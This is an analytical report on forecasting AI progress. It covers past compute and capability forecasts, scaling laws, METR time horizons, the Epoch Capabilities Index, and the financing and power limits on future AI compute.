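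The analyst John Crox later put newer figures from Epoch into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which also accounted for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the forecast date from 2043 to 2030. One badly chosen growth rate, along with some smaller errors in the same direction, had therefore shifted the forecast by more than a decade. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra's model as overconfident because it treated such rates as single fixed numbers. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now think most likely.

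In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050. She did so partly because progress had been faster, and partly because she had decided that AI good enough to automate most AI research would be sufficient, which is a less demanding requirement than automating science in general. The difference between her two medians therefore overstates how much she had learned about the pace of progress.

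It is too early to score her AI forecast. People who now find 2050 implausibly late are comparing it with other forecasts. Her inputs can be checked against data, with mixed results. She predicted spending and chips well but algorithms very badly.

### A trend that slowed down

OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute is a useful test of extrapolation because OpenAI measured the trend carefully and was cautious about its future. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from late 2017, or about tenfold a year. The doubling time was about two years from 1959 to 2012 and 3.4 months from then on.

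The researchers counted the calculations in a model directly where they could. Otherwise they estimated the number from the chips and the training time, assuming the chips ran at about a third of peak speed. The two methods agreed within 10 percent for AlexNet, and the researchers aimed to be right within a factor of 2 or 3 for other models. Errors of that size are small compared with growth of 300,000 times.

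OpenAI wrote that the trend could continue for several more years if there was enough money to be made, but that cost would eventually limit it. That limit seemed far away, because the largest training runs at the time used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds.

If training compute had kept growing tenfold a year while each dollar bought 49 percent more computing each year, spending would have had to grow almost sevenfold a year. From $5 million in 2018, it would have passed $1 trillion in only about six years, around 2024.

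The growth slowed well before that. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations by OpenAI's figures, and GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took roughly the same. At the old pace of tenfold a year, the largest training run of mid-2020 would have been about 500 times larger. Grok 4 in 2025 was about 3,000 times larger than AlphaGo Zero, but at the old pace it would have been about 50 million times larger. Between those two models, compute grew a little less than threefold a year. This is lower than Epoch's 4 to 5 times because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, which lowers growth rates measured from it and raises those measured up to it, as OpenAI's was.

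OpenAI was right that training compute would keep growing much faster than Moore's law. But extrapolating the 3.4-month doubling time it reported would have overestimated training compute by a factor of more than 10,000 within eight years.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest case of a capability arriving late while computing power kept growing. Between 2016 and 2021, the compute used to train notable AI models rose more than a thousandfold, but nearly every prominent promise about self-driving failed.

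| Who and when | What they promised | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | ordinary people could use the cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened to the public in 2020 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Ford, 2016 | cars without steering wheels would carry paying passengers by 2021 | Ford closed down its driverless-car partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
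| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016 | most Lyft rides would be in autonomous cars within five years | people still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
| Musk, 2019 | more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with staff in the cars |

These people were selling cars or raising money, and most of them didn't derive their dates from a chart of computing power, so their missed dates are weak evidence against extrapolating hardware trends. They are better evidence that impressive demonstrations are little help in predicting when a vehicle will be reliable enough to use without a driver.

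Tesla's promises included a forecast about computing power. In October 2016 the company announced that all its new cars had the hardware they needed to drive themselves. It introduced a much faster computer in 2019, and in January 2025 Musk said that customers who had bought the self-driving software would need the 2019 computer replaced also. Tesla knew how fast its computers were but not how much computation driving requires. Moravec and Bostrom tried to fill the same gap in their forecasts by estimating the brain's computing power.

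Sceptics made mistakes too. In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions running to 2050, and he has scored them every year since, beginning with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area. Waymo was offering this to everyone in San Francisco by mid-2024, about eight years earlier than he expected. His error was larger than Brin's, whose forecast was about three years too early.

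### Why errors accumulate

A handful of forecasts can't tell us how far to trust the next one. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and titanium. Starting from a past year, they used only the previous six years of costs to forecast the following years, then compared the forecasts with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

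They describe cost as a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year,

y this year = y last year + μ + a random shock.

μ is the drift, the average yearly change, and the shocks have a typical size K. For transistors, μ was −0.50 and K was 0.24, which means that costs fell by about 40 percent in a typical year.

The usual alternative is to draw a straight line through the logarithms and treat each year's departure from it as temporary. If a factory fire makes chips expensive this year, that method assumes prices will soon return to the old line. In a random walk, prices continue from their new level, so the shock affects every later year. The typical forecast error therefore grows with time even if the forecaster knows μ exactly.

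Forecasters don't know μ exactly, of course. They estimate it from m years of past changes. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the resulting variance of the error τ years ahead as

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the new shocks, which add K² to the variance in each of the τ years. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which has a variance of K²/m. The same error recurs in each of the τ years, which multiplies its variance by τ².

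For example, suppose the logarithm of computing power per dollar has grown by 0.4 a year. That is 49 percent, Epoch's rate for AI chips. Let K be 0.2, and suppose the forecaster has ten years of data and wants to look five years ahead. The central forecast is a gain of e^(5 × 0.4) = e² = 7.4 times. The variance is

0.2² × (5 + 25/10) = 0.04 × 7.5 = 0.3,

so the standard deviation is 0.55. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.07, on either side of 2. It runs from e^0.93 to e^3.07, which is about 2.5 to 22 times.

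| Years ahead | Central gain | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| 5 | 7.4 times | 2.5 to 22 |
| 10 | 55 times | 9.5 to 315 |
| 20 | about 3,000 times | 140 to 62,000 |

Even the bottom of the ten-year range is a big improvement, so a forecaster in this example can be confident that computing will get much cheaper but can't predict by how much to within a factor of 30.

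The true ranges are probably wider. Across the 53 technologies, the errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was around twice as large. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks cancel less than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this widens the five-year range in the example to about 1.8 to 30. They also found signs that progress beyond about eleven years was slightly slower than forecast, although they had much less data for such long periods. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, which suggests that forecasts about computers are less reliable.

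The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

Lafond and colleagues also tested a rival method, which predicts cost from the total number of units ever made instead of from the date. It was about as accurate, because production of most things also grew at a steady rate, so the date and total production could each be predicted from the other. The two methods would give different forecasts if companies stopped increasing their purchases of AI chips. The date-based method would predict that costs keep falling as fast as before, while the production-based method would predict a slower decline.

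All of this concerns cost, which Farmer and Lafond chose because they had the data and could compare it across technologies. Even so, they had trouble with products such as televisions, which changed in quality as well as price. The range of 2.5 to 22 is for how much computing a dollar might buy in five years. The formula doesn't include how much computing a task requires, which Moravec, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Cotra and Tesla all had to guess.

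## How does more computing power make AI more capable?

A language model trained with more compute predicts text better, and the improvement is regular enough for developers to plan around. Models that predict text better can usually do more, but there is no formula for predicting which tasks they will be able to do. Since late 2024, AI companies have also used much more compute to train models on problems whose answers software can check, and to let models reason at length before they answer. Scores on capability tests have risen faster since then.

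### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave "home" a probability of 0.25 after "run", and "home" came next, the error on that token would be 1.39. If it had given "home" a probability of 1, the error would be 0.

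Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that this error falls as a power of training compute. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a fuller formula:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. E is again the error that no amount of compute removes, here because text is partly unpredictable. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with fixed compute must choose between a larger model and more text.

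If the developer always chooses the best balance, the error follows the same kind of curve as Waymo's driving models, with an exponent of about 0.15:

| Training compute (operations) | Error above E | Total error | Typical probability given to the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²² | 0.45 | 2.14 | 11.8% |
| 10²³ | 0.32 | 2.01 | 13.5% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.22 | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.16 | 1.85 | 15.8% |
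| 10²⁶ | 0.11 | 1.80 | 16.5% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the error above E. The first tenfold increase in the table lowers the total error by 0.13, and the last lowers it by only 0.05. Halving the error above E takes about 90 times the compute, which is nearly three years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

The two teams disagreed about how to balance model size against the amount of training text. Kaplan's team found that, with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team found that both should increase about equally, to a little over three times their original size. Hoffmann's team attributed part of the difference to Kaplan's training schedule, which didn't adapt to the length of each run and so made short runs look worse than they had to. Later researchers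 traced another part to how Kaplan's team had counted the parameters of small models.

DeepMind tested its answer by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and learned from 1.4 trillion. The formula gives an error of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On a broad set of exam questions, Gopher got 60 percent right and Chinchilla about 68 percent, so a 0.05 difference in error accompanied a large difference in exam scores.

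### Why prediction error doesn't say what a model can do

The error is an average over all kinds of text. A model can lower it by learning facts, grammar or the style of legal contracts, so a lower average alone doesn't show which of these the model has learned.

Small improvements in a model's accuracy can also sharply raise its success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 13 percent of such tasks. At 99 percent per step it finishes 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent. Someone who looked only at finished tasks would see a sudden jump in ability.

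In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported many abilities that seemed to appear abruptly in large models. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in response that many of these jumps disappear if answers are given partial credit. This makes the jumps less mysterious but hardly helps forecasters, who would need to know in advance how many steps a task has and how reliably a future model will perform each one.

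In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but cite cases where simple ones break down. They don't think anyone can say definitively whether ability grows in proportion to compute or much more slowly. Forecasters therefore also measure ability directly, mainly in two ways.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

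A test that was hard in 2020 is useless for comparing the best models of 2026, because they all get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many tests into one scale. Epoch AI gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, then looks for the values that best fit all the known scores under the formula

expected score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

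The number s describes how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. Suppose s is 1, an old model scores 12 percent and a new model scores 88 percent. The old model's ability is then 2 units below the test's difficulty and the new model's is 2 units above it, so they are 4 units apart. Even if the new model is too good for any older test, this test still links it to the models that took the older ones.

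Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the size of a point is arbitrary. In September 2026 it put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. By Epoch's measure, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Models without reasoning training have improved by only 6 points a year. Scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

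A single number does not show how much a model's ability varies between tasks. The index also depends on the tests that exist, which favour subjects with answers that are easy to mark. Developers can train their models on questions similar to those in the tests.

By Naam's rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each doubling of the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time has come with an increase of about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, that length would double about every 4.3 months.

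### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long people need for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives the task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

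chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

t is the time a person takes to do the task, and β is the steepness of the curve. The fitted value h is called the 50 percent time horizon because the agent's chance of success is one half when t equals h. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

The curve describes the whole set of tasks, so the chance of success on a single task can be far from 50 percent. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

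Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

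From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon doubled while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. The intervals are wide enough that either change could be misleading. For Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply that β is about 0.6. The same curve would give a 90 percent horizon of 18 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, the calculation shows that the length of task a model can "complete" depends heavily on the success rate required.

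METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it moved to a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). On the old tasks, the doubling time over the same period was 165 days, so some of the apparent speed-up came from changing the test.

METR then ran out of hard enough tasks. To measure a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

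METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

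### Is the growth really exponential?

Doubling the time horizon may not always be an equal step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but the assumption worked well outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models made the easier increase mainly in 2023 and 2024, so growth in those years looks more impressive than it was, and growth since then has been harder to achieve.

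Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which flattens towards a ceiling, to METR's results up to November 2025. It fitted better than an exponential and placed the turning point in June 2025. But they measured the fit using the time horizons themselves rather than their logarithms, which favours whichever curve passes closest to the few longest horizons.

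Later results count against that curve. An S-curve like this one reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the turning point with a horizon of just over two hours, so the ceiling can't have been much above four hours. METR has since estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, though on the newer tasks. Ge and colleagues also proposed that progress comes from separate technologies, each of which improves quickly and then levels off. In their account, reasoning has kept up the growth since gains from ordinary training began to slow. A few more months of fast growth can't refute that proposal, because reasoning may not have levelled off yet.

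### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are easier to define than most jobs. They are self-contained, software can mark them, and they rarely involve other people or penalties for mistakes. METR notes that its human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is so small and biased that we can learn almost nothing from the graph. This seems too strong, because errors in the human times would shift all models' horizons together and couldn't easily create the steady growth between them. His objection is more serious for the claim that a particular model can do a particular number of hours' work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, similarly objects to the 50 percent success standard, which is too low for work that has to be reliable.

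Data from inside an AI company allow a check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish real research tasks on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even in October, the agents failed more than half of the tasks in the shorter group, while METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 percent success for a model released months earlier. Naam finds an even larger gap at 80 percent success. He estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes for Google's. The ECI rule of thumb gives a horizon 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's tasks. Experts may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors do, which could explain up to a factor of ten but would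 still leave a gap of about three times.

The growth in the agents' abilities is less disappointing than their current level. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could do at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam reports much slower growth at 80 percent success between June and October. Both could be right if agents are improving at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers learned which tasks to give them. Success rates ranged widely by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

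### Effective compute and better algorithms

Chinchilla outperformed an earlier model trained with the same compute because its developers balanced model size and training data better. Effective compute is a measure that includes such gains as if they came from extra hardware, so matching last year's model with a third of the compute counts as a threefold improvement in algorithms.

Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth by multiplying three yearly factors, 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The result is 11.25, which they round down to about 10. With Epoch's fivefold growth in training compute for language models, the same threefold gain from algorithms would give 15. The algorithm factor is by far the least certain:

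- For image recognition, estimates run from about 1.7 times a year, in the study that Cotra used, to about 3.
- For language models, Genewein and colleagues cite similar or somewhat higher rates, over a shorter period.
- A later study that combined many benchmarks found about 6 times a year.
- Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked backwards from METR's time horizons and got about 3.5 times a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.9 to 37.

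The studies reach different results partly because they measure different things. Some measure only how efficiently a model learns to predict text or label images. Others evaluate finished models, so they also count gains from later training, better data and longer reasoning as algorithmic progress.

The gain from better algorithms also depends on the amount of compute. One estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) later tested the main innovations in small models and added published estimates for the rest, but could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with scale, so a small laboratory that adopted the same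 ideas would have gained far less. Some of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms therefore also required growing compute.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute, since researchers have to test their ideas. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training runs use only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

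After a model has learned to predict text, developers can train it by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the dogfighting software. The model attempts a problem many times, software checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This works best in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

A trained model can also use more compute at inference, by writing out a longer chain of steps or by making several attempts. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success and software can recognise a right answer, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Extra attempts help much less if nothing can check the answers, because the model can't reliably pick the right one.

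Most of the recent increase in time horizons seems to depend on this written reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 sets of questions that they had to answer without it. The 50 percent horizon was about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5, and had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. METR's horizons for models that can reason and use tools are many hours long. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the horizons aren't exactly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

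Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this kind of progress will take a lot of computing power. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared two of OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model, on problems from an American mathematics competition. Both extra reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised the score, but the computing power used for training had to grow by about twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. If 100 times as much reasoning produces a certain improvement, matching it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

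Reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing power partly because the model learns little from each attempt. It may generate 10,000 tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, whereas in ordinary training it gets a correction at every token.

Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute at first because developers had used so little of it. If reinforcement learning takes up 1 percent of a model's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by 9 percent. Once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concludes that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning, which costs money every time the model runs, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

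Epoch AI replies that this burden is temporary for any given level of ability, because newer models reach the same result with fewer tokens and the price of each token falls. Genewein and colleagues cite one study in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and another in which it fell by a factor of 13. If the price fell by a factor of 10 each year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two years.

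Epoch's reply is convincing for things that AI can already do. But reaching a new level of capability for the first time still has a cost, and that is the cost that matters for predicting the best models. Ord's slopes are also less certain than they look, because they come from one company's charts of an early model on one kind of problem.

An experiment by METR suggests that extra spending at inference can stop being worthwhile at fairly low budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. Each could spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up training by about 1 percent and 1.5 percent respectively, while people had needed roughly $2,500 of work for each percent. METR estimated that AI was better value than human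 work only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, but its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

### The Llama and Qwen test

Compute and algorithms improve together over time, so comparing models from different years can't separate their effects. Whitfill and colleagues instead compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use nearly the same methods but differ in size, and therefore in training compute. If their theory is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

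The 30 data points covered about a 10,000-fold range of compute. The researchers measured the Llama models' time horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks. Within the groups, a single shared slope explained most of the variation in time horizon, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The trend levelled off somewhat at the top.

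The levelling may come from Meta training all three sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size by Hoffmann's formula. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that would have given the same prediction error with the best balance of model size and data. This raised R² to 0.949. A curve that bends downwards raised it further, to 0.972, but a more flexible curve would fit at least as well regardless. Two families are too few to tell whether the returns to compute shrink, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

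The slope was about 0.45, so multiplying training compute by ten made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times the compute.

### How much of the progress does compute explain?

If that slope holds for the leading models, fivefold annual growth in training compute multiplies the time horizon by 5^0.454 = 2.1 each year. In METR's original trend, the time horizon doubles every seven months, which multiplies it by 3.3 each year. Training compute would account for about 60 percent of that growth on a log scale. In the faster trend since 2023, the time horizon doubles every 131 days, which multiplies it by 6.9 each year, and training compute would account for less than 40 percent on the same scale. These shares are rough because they apply a slope from two older model families to reasoning models and leave out the compute used for experiments and inference.

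Training compute can't easily explain why progress sped up, because it has grown fairly steadily since 2020. Reasoning seems to be one cause, since models without it have improved less than half as fast on the ECI as the best models.

AI itself may be another. Between August and October 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration, with great uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR also cautioned that Anthropic's index covers tasks that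 are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks the 80 percent is too high because it gives too little credit to the compute used for experiments. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45,

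where labour includes the work done by AI. Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46 percent, while doubling both doubles it. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and once Tadepalli counts that compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

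## What do current trends imply for the next few years?

The computing power available for AI will very probably grow fast until 2028, because companies have planned, financed or begun building much of it. It will probably grow more slowly by 2030 unless they spend far more than analysts now expect. How much that would slow AI progress depends on whether AI can speed up AI research without extra chips, and the evidence on that is unclear.

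### Can companies keep paying?

The cost of training the leading models has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, if a leading model cost $1 billion to train in 2026, one in 2030 would cost $150 billion. For comparison, Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, on buildings, chips and all other equipment, is $220 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Most of the money comes from a few large cloud companies, which build data centres and rent much of the computing power to AI developers. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing 70 percent a year, while operating cash flow, the cash a business produces before it invests anything, was growing 23 percent. Epoch calculated that spending would overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026.

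That has now happened. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, the first such shortfall in records going back to 2011. The gap was only $14 billion, but it would grow to about $280 billion in the same months of 2027 if both of Epoch's trends continued for another year.

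The companies are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use. They can cover the cash shortfall by using savings, borrowing or selling shares. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. When Meta's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) also turned negative, Phillips (2026) wrote in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that investors appeared to be growing wary. Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, reports that Alphabet's shares fell more than 12 percent in a day after its results. It also reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six large builders to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

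AI developers also need loans, and lenders have been willing so far. In November 2025 Anthropic, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, announced a $50 billion building plan. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with it. About $34.5 billion of that is for Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip company Broadcom guarantees most of this debt. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest guaranteed part but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and ranks behind the rest for repayment.

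Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. The deals are good evidence of this for 2026 and 2027, but weaker for 2030. Broadcom's sales depend on demand for AI, so a fall in demand would hurt both the borrower and the guarantor.

The Information argues the opposite, that capital is already the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and a McKinsey projection that demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030. It puts the total cost at close to $7 trillion. Analysts expect the cloud companies to spend much less than that. Their forecasts, in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, add up to about $4.6 trillion for 2027 to 2030.

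### What level spending would do to compute

Those forecasts also imply a sharp change in growth, because analysts expect spending to jump to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay roughly level until 2030. A simple calculation of the effect on the world's stock of AI compute starts from the tripling in 2025 and assumes that purchases of AI chips rise in line with this spending, each dollar buys 49 percent more performance every year, and no chips wear out.

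| Year | Capital spending | Growth in the stock of AI compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $416 billion | 3.0 times |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 2.9 times |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.4 times |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.9 times |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.7 times |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6 times |

The stock would still grow about 13-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, compared with about 70-fold if it kept growing at the 2026 rate.

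Analysts may be too cautious, as they were about 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus forecast for AI spending that year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. But tripling again from $1.1 trillion would be far harder than the tripling from 2024 to 2026, which started from $241 billion.

The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to them at present. But this source of growth is limited, since a developer with 10 percent of the world's compute could increase its share at most tenfold.

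### Electric power

The AI data centre with the largest power capacity in November 2026 was one that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates that it can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

If the largest site's power draw kept doubling at that pace, it would reach about 3,600 megawatts by May 2028. But the largest site now planned, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach only 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of that year. Builders can turn empty land into a working site in under two years, so a new project could still close part of the gap.

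Computing power per site grows faster than electricity use because newer chips do more calculations per watt, but the plans fall short of the trend in computing power too. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to match the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips in January 2028, compared with about 5 million if the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months. Hyperion would still be big enough for a very large training run. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the largest run in 2027 could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents if the trend in training continued.

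Companies also announce more data-centre capacity than they will build. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 proposed sites of over 100 megawatts each. The institute, which advises data-centre operators, expects that companies will build half of these sites and that half of those will reach their planned power, so only about a quarter of the planned power would be in active use.

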